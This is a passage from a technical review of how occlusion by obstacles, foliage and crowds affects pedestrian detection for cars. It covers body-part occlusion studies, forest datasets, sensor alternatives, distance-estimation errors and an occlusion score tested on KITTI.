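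In *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023) tested a related design, in which a second detector runs beside the first and the system raises a warning wherever the second finds something the first missed. On 11,691 everyday photographs from COCO, using a one-stage detector called FCOS, a second whole-person detector flagged 320 missed people and raised 42 false warnings. A detector trained on eight body parts, such as heads and lower legs, flagged 2,352 missed people and raised 620 false warnings. A second whole-person detector apparently tends to miss the same people as the first.

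The part detector would probably help less in a car. The main detector in this study had trained on only about 13,500 images and performed poorly on COCO, so it missed many people whom the part detector could then find. The test images were also not road scenes, and the results don't separate occluded people from others. But the study suggests a design that needs less computation than three networks. A single network trained on both whole people and body parts flagged 2,487 missed people with 698 false warnings, and its own person detections included fewer false alarms.

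### Hidden joints in 195,000 street pedestrians

*Beyond Overall Accuracy*, from September 2025, used existing labels for 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities, instead of pasting in obstacles. The labels come from a version of EuroCity Persons in which annotators marked 17 points on each body and whether each was visible. The researchers call these points joints, though they include the eyes, ears and nose. They tested five detectors designed for pedestrians and three versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector.

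For each joint, they compared the miss rate among people with that joint hidden to the miss rate among people with it visible. They used a Z-test, which estimates whether a difference this large could plausibly arise by chance. With so many pedestrians, a gap of about half a percentage point would already pass, so they also calculated Cohen's $h$, a measure of the size of a difference that does not depend on the size of the sample. For miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$,

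$$h = 2\left|\arcsin\sqrt{m_1}-\arcsin\sqrt{m_2}\right|$$

A rise from 10% to 30% gives an $h$ of 0.52, and a rise from 40% to 60% gives 0.40. The table shows averages over the eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25, with left and right joints combined.

| Hidden joint | Rise in miss rate (percentage points) | Cohen's $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Knee | 23 | 0.55 |
| Ankle | 23 | 0.55 |
| Hip | 18 | 0.44 |
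| Elbow | 13 | 0.32 |
| Shoulder | 13 | 0.30 |
| Wrist | 11 | 0.28 |
| Ear | 6 | 0.14 |
| Eye | 4 | 0.11 |
| Nose | 4 | 0.11 |

Every difference was statistically significant. A hidden joint raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points in the lower body, 12.2 in the upper body and 4.7 in the head. The ranking was the same when the researchers repeated the analysis with only people taller than 110 pixels, so small, distant figures do not explain it.

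The effect of occlusion differed greatly between detectors. A hidden right knee raised the miss rate of Cascade R-CNN by 7 points and that of the largest YOLOv12 model by 34.

Much of the harm comes through low confidence scores, as in the KITTI experiment. With no confidence threshold, the largest YOLOv12 model missed 5.5% of all pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.5 it missed 27.5%, so for roughly a fifth of the pedestrians it had drawn an acceptable box but scored it below 0.5. The threshold also changes how much hidden legs matter. For F2DNet, a pedestrian detector, a hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 12 points at a threshold of 0.25 and by 21 points at 0.5.

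#### Pose and direction

In the same study, detectors missed people standing with straight, parallel legs more often than people with their legs apart or a knee bent, by 6.8 points on average. Straight elbows raised the miss rate by 4.9 points compared with bent ones. People seen from the side had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than people facing away.

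The result for side views is a concern because someone crossing the road usually appears side-on to an approaching car. The leg result is less clear because annotators have to guess where hidden legs are and may tend to draw them straight. The group with parallel legs could then include more people behind obstacles, and occlusion would account for some of the 6.8 points.

### Why the studies disagree

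Both studies show that detectors use the whole body and that covering either half makes detection worse, but their results differ on which half matters more. Two other experiments, which hid selected body parts and left the rest of each person unchanged, suggest that the upper body matters more.

Galdi and Giot, in *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*, replaced parts of each pedestrian's box with a plain patch of its average colour. Using the same kind of covering on both halves avoids the main weakness of the cardboard box and the brick wall. The detector, a version of Cascade R-CNN, had an average precision of 0.865 for uncovered people, 0.684 with the lower half covered and 0.353 with the upper half covered. It found 57% of people when they were uncovered, 50% with the lower half covered and 30% with the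 upper half covered.

Drones took the images from above, which makes people's legs look shorter. The upper half of the box may therefore contain more of the body than it would in an image from a car's camera, so the gap in confidence between the halves could be smaller on a road. The detector was also trained on CrowdHuman, where crowds probably hide many more legs than heads.

Covering just the head, the top eighth of the box, lowered average precision only to 0.820. This fits the street study, where hidden eyes and noses had little effect, and the finding by Gilroy and colleagues that detection declines with occlusion whether or not the head is visible. Average precision falls much more when the shoulders and torso are covered too.

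In *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection*, Günder, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) used images from EuroCity Persons, the same collection as the street study. They hid many random combinations of body parts on 98 large pedestrians and calculated how much each part contributed to the detector's result, measured as the detector's confidence multiplied by the overlap of the boxes. The torso and face contributed most. The choice of images therefore seems unlikely to explain why the street study ranked the legs first.

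The more likely explanation is that *Beyond Overall Accuracy* counts a joint as hidden even when the person's own body hides it. Most people with hidden eyes may be facing away, and detectors find those people most reliably. Suppose 80% of the people with hidden eyes are facing away and 20% are behind an obstacle. If detectors miss 20% of the first group (the same as for people with visible eyes) and 45% of the second, they miss 25% overall. Hidden eyes then appear to raise the miss rate by only 5 percentage points, although being behind an obstacle raises it by 25.

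A hidden ankle more likely means that something stands in front of the person. A parked car, for example, may also hide the knees and hips, so the 23 points attributed to the ankle include the effect of everything else the car covers. The obstruction may also be another person, since the study does not separate crowds from street objects as Feifel and colleagues did. Comparing people with the same share of the body hidden, or estimating the effects of all 17 joints together, would give a fairer ranking, and the existing labels should be enough for a first attempt.

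If all else is equal, covering a pedestrian's upper half probably hurts detection more than covering the lower half. Hidden legs can still account for more of the misses on real streets, because cars, walls and hedges block the view from the ground up.

### From a pasted wall to a hedge

The brick wall in the KITTI experiment is a reasonable stand-in for a dense, trimmed hedge, since both are opaque and have a fairly level top. The cardboard box is a poorer stand-in for a low branch, which has gaps and an irregular edge. Neither Henriksson's team nor the street study tested vegetation separately. Günder and colleagues found that the torso mattered considerably more when they covered body parts with random noise than when software filled those parts in to match the surroundings. The texture of an obstacle can therefore change the result, so these figures may not hold for leaves.

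Unlike a real hedge, the pasted wall always reached the waist, because the program scaled it to each pedestrian. A hedge 1 m high hides about 59% of a 1.7 m adult standing directly behind it, and about 87% of a 1.15 m child. The low rate of lost detections with the wall, 1.0%, therefore doesn't show how often a detector would miss a child behind such a hedge.

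## People seen through leaves and branches

Unlike a wall or a trimmed hedge, a loose bush has gaps, so a person behind it shows through in many small, separate pieces. Pegoraro and Pflugfelder (2020) call this fragmented occlusion in *The Problem of Fragmented Occlusion in Object Detection* and found that standard detectors failed even when the occlusion was moderate.

In a hypothetical image, two people each fill a block 60 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall. A wall hides the lower half of one person. A bush hides half of the other, with its leaves and gaps simplified to a chessboard of 10-pixel squares.

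| | Behind the wall | Behind the bush |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden share | 50% | 50% |
| Visible pieces | 1 | 60 |
| Visible part of the person's outline | 260 pixels, in one line | 260 pixels, in 24 short pieces |
| Edge between person and obstacle | 60 pixels | 2,140 pixels |

A pixel count rates these two people as equally hidden, while the CityPersons box method would rate the one behind the bush as fully visible. They are very different inputs for a detector, because the leaves add about 36 times as much edge as the wall, and none of it follows the shape of a body. A grid cell 16 pixels wide in the middle of the torso above the wall contains only the person, whereas every cell of that size on the person behind the bush also contains leaves.

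An ordinary obstacle usually leaves at least one recognisable part of a person clearly visible, such as the head or an arm. Pegoraro and Pflugfelder argue that detectors depend on such parts, and that foliage may leave none of them clearly visible.

### Three videos from a forest

Their work was for the surveillance of wooded EU borders. They recorded three videos of people behind trees, and annotators drew 33,933 boxes on 18,360 frames. The figure of nearly 40,000 labelled images in the paper's introduction probably refers to the boxes. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so the data contain much less variety than 18,360 unrelated images would.

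The researchers graded occlusion as none (L0), slight (L1), moderate (L2) or heavy (L3). They illustrate the grades with pictures but give no percentages, so readers can't put the results on the same scale as those from the previous comparison of pedestrian detectors, which used ten occlusion bands.

The researchers tested Faster R-CNN, YOLO, Mask R-CNN and a version of Mask R-CNN they had retrained for foliage. They report the results only as precision-recall curves. No model, including the retrained one, was accurate or robust enough at L2 or L3.

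### One person, several boxes

In one of the forest images, branches hide most of a person, and the detector draws a box around only the part it detects. That box has an IoU of about 0.2 with the hand-drawn box, so the usual IoU threshold counts the result as both a miss and a false positive, even though the detector found the person.

In another image, the detector returns two boxes for one person. This can happen when it detects a head and a whole body separately. Non-maximum suppression does not remove the extra box, because a head fills only a few percent of the body's box and the overlap is too small. Boxes around a shoulder and a shin would not overlap at all. When two or three people stand behind the same branches, it is hard to tell which box belongs to whom.

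Under heavy occlusion, even human annotators can often tell only roughly where a person is, not where the body ends, so there is no reliable box to compare with the detector's. Pegoraro and Pflugfelder conclude that recall is still meaningful in such cases, but precision is basically undefined.

They therefore replaced the IoU rule with a simpler test. For each labelled person, they cut out the largest region of the image that contained no part of anyone else's box and ran the model on that region. Any detection there counted as correct. They measured false alarms on 45,340 regions without people.

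This test is lenient because the position of the box does not matter. A model that reported a person in 10% of all regions, whatever they contained, would score a recall of 10% without recognising anybody. The leniency makes the models' poor results at L2 and L3 more convincing.

### Training on pasted trees

To train Mask R-CNN to detect people behind foliage, the researchers pasted artificial trees over COCO photographs of people. They cut 14 tree trunks and a few leaves out of their forest images, and a program added random branches to the trunks. The program placed each tree at a random horizontal position and angle, then removed the covered pixels from each person's outline so that the network learned to mark only the visible parts.

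The retrained network did no better than the original at detecting unobstructed people, but it was clearly better at occlusion levels L1 and L2. The abstract limits the claimed gain to slight occlusion, which is the safer reading because performance at L2 remained inadequate. The size of the gain is uncertain without published numbers.

The improvement might also be smaller in another forest, because the trunks and leaves used in training came from the test videos, so the network had already trained on some of the vegetation that hid people in the test. It is less likely that training only on pictures of people made the network better at detecting people in general, because it should then have improved at L0 too.

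### A larger test in 2026

For *ForestPersons*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) filmed volunteers who stood, sat or lay in woodland as if they were lost, and labelled 204,078 views of people in 96,482 images. The cameras were 1.5 to 2 m above the ground, so their viewpoint was much closer to a car's than a drone's or surveillance mast's would be. Annotators graded each person's visibility as 20%, 40%, 70% or 100%. The researchers trained ten detectors on these images, and average precision rose with visibility for people in all three poses.

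A Faster R-CNN trained on street images from CityPersons had an average precision of 0.387 on CityPersons but only 0.059 on the forest images. When trained on people in COCO, the same detector scored 0.540 on COCO and 0.408 on the forest images. With training on forest images, its score there rose to 0.644.

Foliage can't explain all of the CityPersons result, because about 60% of the people in the forest images are fully visible. Many of them sit or lie down, which pedestrians in street images rarely do. The forest annotators also boxed only the visible parts of each person, while the main CityPersons boxes enclose the whole body and always have the same tall, narrow shape. A detector that learned to draw those boxes would score lower on a person lying down, even in plain view.

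The comparison between seasons says more about leaves. The table gives the average precision of Faster R-CNN.

| Training images | Tested in summer | Tested in autumn | Tested in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer only | 0.657 | 0.669 | 0.346 |
| Winter only | 0.187 | 0.117 | 0.615 |
| All seasons | 0.659 | 0.716 | 0.640 |

After training on bare winter woods, the detector lost more than two thirds of its score in summer. Snow, light and clothing also change with the season, so leaves are only part of the reason. Kim and colleagues describe performance as relatively stable when training on summer images and testing on winter ones, but this detector's score fell by almost half. When the training images came from all seasons, the detector did at least as well in summer as in winter. This suggests that a car's detector trained mostly on leafless streets could do badly in June, and that adding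 summer images may be enough to fix it.

Newer general-purpose detectors detect people in forests more accurately, even without special training. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that detect whatever the user names in text. It used the same images of people in forests, along with 4,427 images of lost belongings. Before any forest training, the models' average precision for people was between 0.543 and 0.580, compared with 0.408 for the COCO-trained Faster R-CNN. Training on forest images raised the best model to 0.679 but barely helped two of the others. The study does not separate these scores by visibility, so it is unclear how much of the improvement applies to people behind dense leaves.

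### How detection of trees declines

In *SilvaScenes*, Duclos, Guimont-Martin and colleagues (2025) give clearer numbers for the effect of increasing cover, though their targets are tree trunks rather than people. They photographed 1,421 trees in natural forests in Quebec and estimated by eye, in four bands, how much of each trunk was hidden by leaves, branches or other obstacles. Their best model had an mAP of 0.806 for trunks less than 25% hidden, about 0.50 for the next band and 0.241 for trunks at least 75% hidden.

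Recall fell much less than mAP. It dropped by about 12 percentage points from the first band to the second and by 28.5 points from the first to the last, so the model still found many trunks that it could not outline well. Scoring may also explain part of the difference. A false alarm has no occlusion level, so an evaluation may count it against every band, which lowers mAP most in bands with few trees. Only about one tree in seven was in the most hidden band, while roughly half were in the least hidden. False alarms do not affect recall, so recall is probably the better guide.

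These scores dropped early, between the first two bands, whereas Gilroy's team found a slow decline for pedestrians. A trunk is a plain vertical shape with no head or limbs to recognise, so the occlusion level at which trunk detection fails does not transfer to people. But the gap between finding a target and outlining it is consistent with the forest videos, where boxes often enclosed only fragments.

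When the researchers increased image resolution in steps from 0.1 to 1.6 megapixels, mAP and recall for trunks both rose by about 20 points, with no sign of levelling off. They did not repeat this test for each occlusion band, so it is still a guess that higher resolution helps most behind leaves.

### From the forest to the roadside

The gaps between a bush's leaves take up fewer pixels when the bush is farther from the camera. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 5 cm gap is 5 pixels wide at 10 m and 2.5 pixels wide at 20 m. At 20 m, even the finest grid cells of a common YOLO model, which are 8 pixels wide, would each cover several leaves and gaps. The forest results for people near the camera may therefore overstate how well a detector would find a pedestrian farther up the road.

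A car's movement only slowly changes which parts of a person are visible through a bush. Suppose a person stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path, behind a bush that is 1 m nearer the car. As the car drives from 30 m to 20 m away, the camera's line of sight to any point on the body moves only 5 cm across the bush, about the width of one gap. A pedestrian walking across the view at 1.4 m/s covers the same 5 cm in less than a twentieth of a second, so new parts of the body come into view much faster than when the person stands still.

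Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026), in *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, use this movement to reconstruct the hidden object. Their program shifts each frame of a video so that the object stays in one place, then averages the frames. If leaves hide a share $\rho$ of the object in each frame, an average pixel is roughly

$$(1-\rho)\times\text{object} + \rho\times\text{leaves}$$

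The object's pattern is faint but constant, while the leaves blur into an even grey. The object's speed is not known in advance, so the program tries different shifts and keeps the one that gives the average the most contrast.

They tested this on 300 artificial videos of a cartoon ape behind random triangles. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, had to choose the right label from a list that included others such as deer and helicopter. On single frames, it failed once more than 30% of the ape was hidden. With about 90% hidden, it was right for 2% of single frames and 70% of the averaged images.

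The program was tested on few real scenes. In a park, CLIP recognised a walker behind foliage in an image made by averaging 20 frames. The program also made walkers in two forest videos more visible, but the researchers had to mark the area of interest by hand in the one filmed with a turning camera. In a test with a car behind a garden fence, the repeated slats caused the program to select the wrong speed.

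The program would also have trouble with video from a moving car, because it assumes that the object moves steadily sideways and stays the same size. A pedestrian appears 50% taller in the image at 20 m than at 30 m. Collecting 25 frames at 30 frames a second also takes 0.8 seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels 11 m in that time. Networks that learn to combine frames might be more flexible. *Robust object localization under fragmented occlusion* (Auer, 2022) reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.955 for one such network that locates people behind foliage, but the dataset was made for the same thesis.

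Lowering the confidence threshold is a simpler way to keep weak detections of fragments, but vegetation also causes false alarms. In *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, Manzini and Murphy (2023) ran a detector on drone images from a real search in Japan, and it mistook tree limbs and rocks for people and missed members of the search team. At a roadside, a detector with a low threshold might make a car brake for branches. Wind could make this worse. Moving vegetation can upset methods that rely on motion, according to *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), a paper on detecting people in orchards.

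### Thermal cameras, lidar and radar

A thermal camera makes a warm person stand out from cool leaves, which helps to connect the visible parts of the body. In *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests Using RGB Imaging* (2026), a method that combined many aerial colour images found people with an average precision of 0.805, compared with 0.922 for a thermal method. But leaves also block body heat. *Video based detection algorithms in FOLDOUT*, a review from the border project that funded the 2020 experiment, covers both colour and thermal cameras and concludes that current detectors perform inadequately under moderate to heavy fragmented occlusion.

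Lidar also needs a clear line to its target, though it can use small gaps. If its pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 7 cm apart at 20 m, and about 170 of them would hit an uncovered person 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall. If a bush hid 80% of the person, about 35 would still get through. Because lidar measures distance, software could separate those 35 points from the leaves in front, but it is less clear whether the software could recognise them as a person.

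Jain and Kothari (2026), in *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion*, placed a bright white panel behind about 30 cm of vegetation and scanned it for nine minutes from a tripod. The panel was indistinguishable in the resulting scan of 29 million points, even though part of it was visible to the eye. The test used only one arrangement and one scanner, but a stationary white panel should be easier to detect than a pedestrian.

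Kubelka, Kotlyar and colleagues (2026), in *Viking Hill Dataset*, had better results with tree trunks. They drove a small robot through a Swedish wood in May 2024 and again in June, when the undergrowth often reached above its sensors. The camera's recall for trunks within 10 m fell from 97% in May to 90% in June. For 78% of the trunks that the camera missed in June, the lidar software labelled at least 70% of the points correctly. The radar software did so for 36%.

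Lidar was a useful backup to the camera, but this does not show that it detected anything through leaves. Strong sunlight caused some of the camera's misses, and the researchers saw few trunks directly behind bushes at such short range. A trunk is also easier to identify from a few lidar points than a person, who may be bending or partly turned away.

Longer radar waves pass through foliage better than the roughly 4 mm waves used by current car radar. Kubelka's team describes an earlier experiment in which a 2.2 GHz radar (wavelength about 14 cm) located a tree trunk behind 2 m of dense undergrowth. That radar had to move along a set path past a motionless scene, and it produced a map of echoes without identifying the object. In *A C-Band Fully Polarimetric Automotive Synthetic Aperture Radar*, Merlo (2021) demonstrated foliage penetration with a vehicle radar at wavelengths of roughly 4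 to 8 cm, but expected such a system to need significant further work before production.

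## Where the hidden pedestrian is: errors in box and distance

A car that detects a person behind a hedge must also estimate how far away that person is. With a single camera, software can estimate this from the height of the box around the person or from a depth map, which estimates the distance at every pixel. If the box stops at the top of the hedge, the person seems farther away than they are. A depth map tends to make the person seem too close, because it gives the distance to the hedge. *Occlusion for Free* uses the difference between these two estimates to recognise hidden pedestrians.

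### Full-body and visible-part boxes

CityPersons gives each pedestrian a full-body box and a box around the visible part. KITTI's boxes cover the full body. Pedestrian detectors usually learn to output the full-body box, so for a half-hidden person they have to estimate where the hidden part is.

A box around only the visible 60% of a person, as in the earlier hedge example, has an IoU of 0.6 with the full-body box. It passes the usual threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.75. When researchers average mAP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, this box meets at most three of them. If the annotators had labelled only visible parts, its IoU would be 1. A detector can therefore get very different results on the same images depending on the labelling rule.

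The choice of box also affects training. A detector learns from candidate boxes, and a candidate counts as an example of a person if it overlaps a labelled box enough. Lu and Ma (2019), in *Occluded Pedestrian Detection with Visible IoU and Box Sign Predictor*, point out that ordinary IoU ignores which part of the person is hidden, so a candidate that contains mostly hedge can count as a good example. They therefore include the visible share when choosing candidates. *SADet* (2020) compares candidates with the visible part when little of a person shows, but still trains the detector to output the full-body box.

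Automatic labels can be too short as well. *AmodalBox* (2026), a method for labelling objects in 3D, estimates an object's full extent because simpler methods often fit the box only to the visible part. This helped most with large objects such as buses and trailers. For pedestrians with very few laser points, however, fitting the box tightly to those points worked better and raised average precision from 46.7 to 62.0 out of 100.

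### From box height to distance

A person twice as far away looks half as tall. For a camera with focal length $f$ in pixels, a person of height $S$ and a box $h$ pixels tall, the distance is

$$z = \frac{fS}{h}$$

With $f$ = 720 and $S$ = 1.83 m, a person at 10 m is about 132 pixels tall. If the box covers only 60% of that height, or 79 pixels, the formula gives a distance of 16.7 m. The error grows in proportion to distance, so with the same fraction covered, a person at 20 m is estimated to be at 33 m. On NIST's assumptions, a car at 30 mph needs 25.6 m to stop, so the software would wrongly calculate that the car had enough room.

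Differences in people's heights usually matter much less. *Perceiving Humans* (2020) puts the resulting error at about 1 m for a pedestrian 20 m away. Children are an exception if the software assumes an adult's height. A child 1.15 m tall, 10 m away and in full view, would seem to be 15.9 m away. If a hedge also cut the box to 60% of its height, the child would seem to be 26.5 m away.

Software can also calculate distance from the point where the box meets the road. From a camera 1.5 m above flat ground, feet 10 m away appear 108 pixels below the horizon. If the box of the adult in the example ends at the top of the hedge, its lower edge is only 55 pixels below the horizon, so the software calculates a distance of 19.5 m. A branch in front of the head does not affect this estimate, although hiding the upper body probably harms detection more than hiding the feet does.

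Networks that estimate a 3D box directly from one image also do badly on hidden objects. *MonoMIP* (2026) reports that on KITTI, an earlier network, MonoDGP, had an average precision of 17.1 out of 100 for fully visible cars, 5.8 for partly hidden ones and 0.65 for largely hidden ones. The MonoMIP network reached only 1.49 for largely hidden cars. KITTI's test for cars is strict, requiring a 3D IoU of 0.7. An otherwise perfect box 4 m long fails if it is just over 0.7 m too near or too far along its length. Hidden cars may also be farther away, so occlusion may not account for the whole drop.

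### Why a depth map errs the other way

A depth network estimates the distance to the visible surface at each pixel. In the box around a person behind a hedge, many pixels show the hedge. If the software uses one of the smallest distances in the box as the person's distance, it gets the distance to the hedge instead.

*Deep in the Jungle* (Raynes, Brookes and colleagues, 2026) shows this error with real leaves. The study estimated the distance of wild chimpanzees in videos from fixed forest cameras. One method took the 20th percentile of the distances in the box, the value that a fifth of the pixels fell below. For a chimpanzee 6.5 m away behind foliage, it gave 4.40 m. A second method, in which software outlined the animal and took the distance at the centre of the outline, gave 6.96 m. In a hazy image of another chimpanzee, at 4.5 m, the outlining failed and both methods gave about 2.6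 m.

These are single examples. Across all the frames compared, the same box method placed chimpanzees 0.59 m too far away on average, so foliage was not the main source of error. Underestimating the distance to a pedestrian is safer for the pedestrian than overestimating it, but it can make a car brake needlessly.

### Using the disagreement to detect occlusion

The method relies on boxes that keep their full height, so that the box height gives roughly the right distance to the pedestrian. The depth map gives the distance to the obstacle, and a gap between the two distances suggests occlusion. In one KITTI image, the height and depth estimates were 10.5 m and 10.7 m for a visible pedestrian, and 20.8 m and 13.6 m for a hidden one.

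The score is the smallest distance in the box multiplied by the height of the box:

$$\text{score} = d_{\min} \times h$$

For a person in plain view, $d_{\min}$ is close to $z$, so at any distance the score is close to $fS$, about 1,320 in the example above. For a person at 10 m behind an obstacle at 7 m, the score falls to about 920. A lower score suggests occlusion. Because $f$ and the assumed $S$ are the same for everyone, the software can rank people by score without knowing either, and it needs no training on occlusion labels.

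The score depends on how far the obstacle stands in front of the person, which is a serious weakness when the obstacle is a roadside plant. A bush half a metre in front of someone at 10 m lowers the score by only 5%, however much of the person it hides. Heights among the visible pedestrians varied by about 6%, so the bush's effect is hard to distinguish from that of a slightly shorter person. KITTI's heavily hidden pedestrians had a median score about 31% lower than visible ones. For a person 17 m away, this corresponds to an obstacle roughly 5 m in front. A hedge directly in front of the person would lower the score much less.

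A fully visible child 1.15 m tall would score 37% lower than an adult and could look heavily hidden. This mistake would be fairly harmless if the car responded by slowing down.

#### Results on KITTI

The researchers trained the detector YOLOv8x on KITTI three times and combined it with Depth Anything V2, a ready-made depth network. They matched 1,941 detections from the test images to 682 people, so one person could count up to three times, once per training run. KITTI's annotators labelled each person as fully visible, partly hidden, largely hidden or unknown. The "heavy" group combines the last two labels, so it may include some people who were not largely hidden.

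The main measure is the AUC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen hidden pedestrian as more hidden than a randomly chosen visible one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.909 for heavy occlusion and 0.775 for partial occlusion.

A car would need a cut-off score, and AUC does not show how well any particular cut-off works. If each group's scores followed a bell curve of the same width, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of visible people would flag about 73% of heavily hidden people and 42% of partly hidden ones. The method is therefore much less useful when only a person's legs are behind a bush.

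Hidden pedestrians were on average 16.9 m away and visible ones 13.2 m, so a score that measured only distance could have looked successful. The researchers therefore repeated the test within distance bands.

| Distance | Visible people | Heavily hidden people | AUC, heavy | AUC, partial | AUC of distance alone, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 137 | 10 | 0.917 | 0.735 | 0.594 |
| 10–20 m | 156 | 55 | 0.894 | 0.728 | 0.457 |
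| Over 20 m | 112 | 41 | 0.925 | 0.844 | 0.469 |
| All | 420 | 107 | 0.909 | 0.775 | 0.624 |

Within each distance band, distance alone did little better than guessing, while the score worked about as well as it did overall. This is good evidence that the score measures more than distance, though the closest band has only ten heavily hidden people.

The result also depends on the depth network. If all its distances are 20% too large, the ranking stays the same. If it adds a constant 2 m, nearby people get higher scores than distant ones, so the score begins to measure distance. Artificially adding 2 m lowered the AUC in the weakest band from 0.894 to 0.839, and adding 4 m lowered it to 0.800. Engineers can check for this without occlusion labels by testing whether the scores of visible people change with distance.

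#### Short boxes and missed people

The median detected box was 99% to 100% as tall as the hand-drawn one at every occlusion level. But 15% of the boxes for largely hidden people were more than 10% too short, and most of these had low confidence scores. For visible people, 1% of the boxes were that short.

The 15% probably understates the problem, because a detection had to reach an IoU of 0.5 to count. A box around only the top 45% of a person would count as a miss. The detector missed 27% of largely hidden people, 10% of partly hidden people and 3% of visible people, and some of those misses may have been boxes that were far too short.

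People the detector misses get no score. With hand-drawn boxes for all 709 labelled pedestrians, the AUC for heavy occlusion was 0.888, so the score still worked fairly well on the harder cases. In a car, the misses would matter more. If the detector finds 73% of largely hidden people and the cut-off flags 73% of those, the system detects and flags only about 53% of all largely hidden people.

The researchers warn that a detector whose boxes shrink under occlusion would weaken the signal, but whether it does depends on where the obstacle is. A box containing only the visible 60% of a person at 10 m scores about 790. With an obstacle at 7 m, a full box would score 920, so the shorter box's lower score makes the occlusion more obvious. With an obstacle at 4 m, a full box would score about 530, so shortening it would weaken the signal. In both cases, the distance calculated from the shortened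 box would be wrong.

#### Tests in simulation and on a robot

The second test used 573 images from the CARLA simulator with 3,293 pedestrians. The researchers rendered each scene with and without the obstacles and counted each person's visible pixels. This gives an exact occlusion level, which KITTI lacks. They classed a person as hidden if less than 80% was visible.

The AUC was 0.819, compared with 0.644 for distance alone. The hidden group includes people who were only slightly covered, so the fairest comparison is with KITTI's result for any level of occlusion, 0.826. The AUC fell from 0.969 within 5 m to 0.739 beyond 25 m.

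The simulator supplied perfect full-body boxes, so the experiment tested the depth part of the method but not the detector. The researchers had also chosen a version of the depth network by comparing each version's estimates with the simulator's true distances. The simulated camera was only 15 cm above the ground, as on a small robot, whereas a car's camera would see over many low obstacles.

The method did worse on a recording from a robot on real roads. With a fixed cut-off, its score was no better than that of flagging the smallest boxes. The researchers have not tested the method in dense crowds, at night or in rain, and do not claim that it runs in real time. On a laptop processor without a graphics chip, one image took 6.3 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph would travel 85 m. The depth network took almost all of that time, and a car's hardware would be much faster.

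### Training remedies and the Lagos images

The study turned to this score after attempts to improve the detector itself. It compared 81 models, 54 trained on KITTI and 27 on CityPersons, to test the three remedies mentioned earlier: masking, estimated depth and attention. The table shows the change in mAP at an IoU of 0.5 compared with the same detector without the remedy.

| Remedy | Training data and model | Training runs | Change overall | Change on hard cases |
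|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking in a grid | KITTI, large | 3 | +0.009 | +0.041 |
| Masking random patches | CityPersons, large | 3 | +0.001 | −0.004 |
| Depth from MiDaS | KITTI, large | 3 | −0.023 | −0.012 |
| Depth from MiDaS | KITTI, small | 1 | −0.075 | −0.143 |
| Depth from Depth Anything V2 | KITTI, small | 1 | −0.056 | −0.093 |
| Attention | KITTI, small | 1 | −0.030 | −0.055 |

Only masking on KITTI gave a noticeable gain on hard cases. The last three rows each come from a single training run, and the researchers treat them as results for those particular models, not as evidence that the remedies generally fail.

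They also labelled 1,290 pedestrians in 350 street images from Lagos, Nigeria. A detector trained on KITTI scored 0.881 on KITTI's own test images but 0.448 in Lagos. Masking did not help. The score with masking was 0.415, and results varied widely between runs. A detector trained on CityPersons scored 0.715 on its own test images and 0.736 in Lagos.

The paper's summary stresses that a detector trained on KITTI, which was recorded on German roads, lost half its accuracy in Lagos. But a detector trained on CityPersons, whose images also come mostly from Germany, lost none. The cause therefore seems to be something specific to KITTI, such as its less crowded scenes or smaller variety of streets. Because the two datasets differ in many ways, the paper concludes only that the CityPersons model transferred better. The Lagos images have no occlusion labels, so they don't test the occlusion score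 or the effect of occlusion.

### Does stated position uncertainty rise with occlusion?

Some detectors output an uncertainty for the position and size of each box, separate from the confidence score. The usual method trains the network to predict both a value $\mu$, such as the position of an edge, and a variance $\sigma^2$. If the true value is $y$, the training penalty is

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

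A large variance reduces the penalty for a big error but increases the second term. The total loss is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict how large its error is likely to be. If boxes are harder to draw around hidden people, the network should predict higher uncertainty for those boxes.

Kraus and Dietmayer (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection*, found this pattern among pedestrians in EuroCity Persons. Their version of YOLO sorts its predictions by nine standard box sizes. The correlation between occlusion level and the variance of the box's width reached 0.50 for some sizes but was close to zero for others. For height, it reached 0.45. A correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, so a high uncertainty estimate is weak evidence that a particular person is hidden. The detector may have been less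 certain about hidden people partly because annotators had guessed their full extent.

Kraus and Dietmayer also measured how much the prediction changed when they randomly switched off parts of the network. This change estimates the model's uncertainty due to limited training, and it did not correlate with occlusion.

In *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2023) found that estimated uncertainty about an object's location was 34% lower for visible objects than for hidden ones on BDD100K, a large set of driving images. After calibration, it was 40% lower. Both figures exclude traffic lights and signs, so the result may not hold for a sign behind a branch. Lights and signs had about twice the average uncertainty of other objects, even though annotators had marked only 8% of them as hidden.

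Neither finding fully separates occlusion from distance. *Occlusion for Free* makes the same criticism of *MonoLoco* (2019), which estimated pedestrians' distances from one camera, with an uncertainty for each. Grouping predictions by box size, as Kraus and Dietmayer did, helps separate the two because distant people have smaller boxes.

#### Recent work

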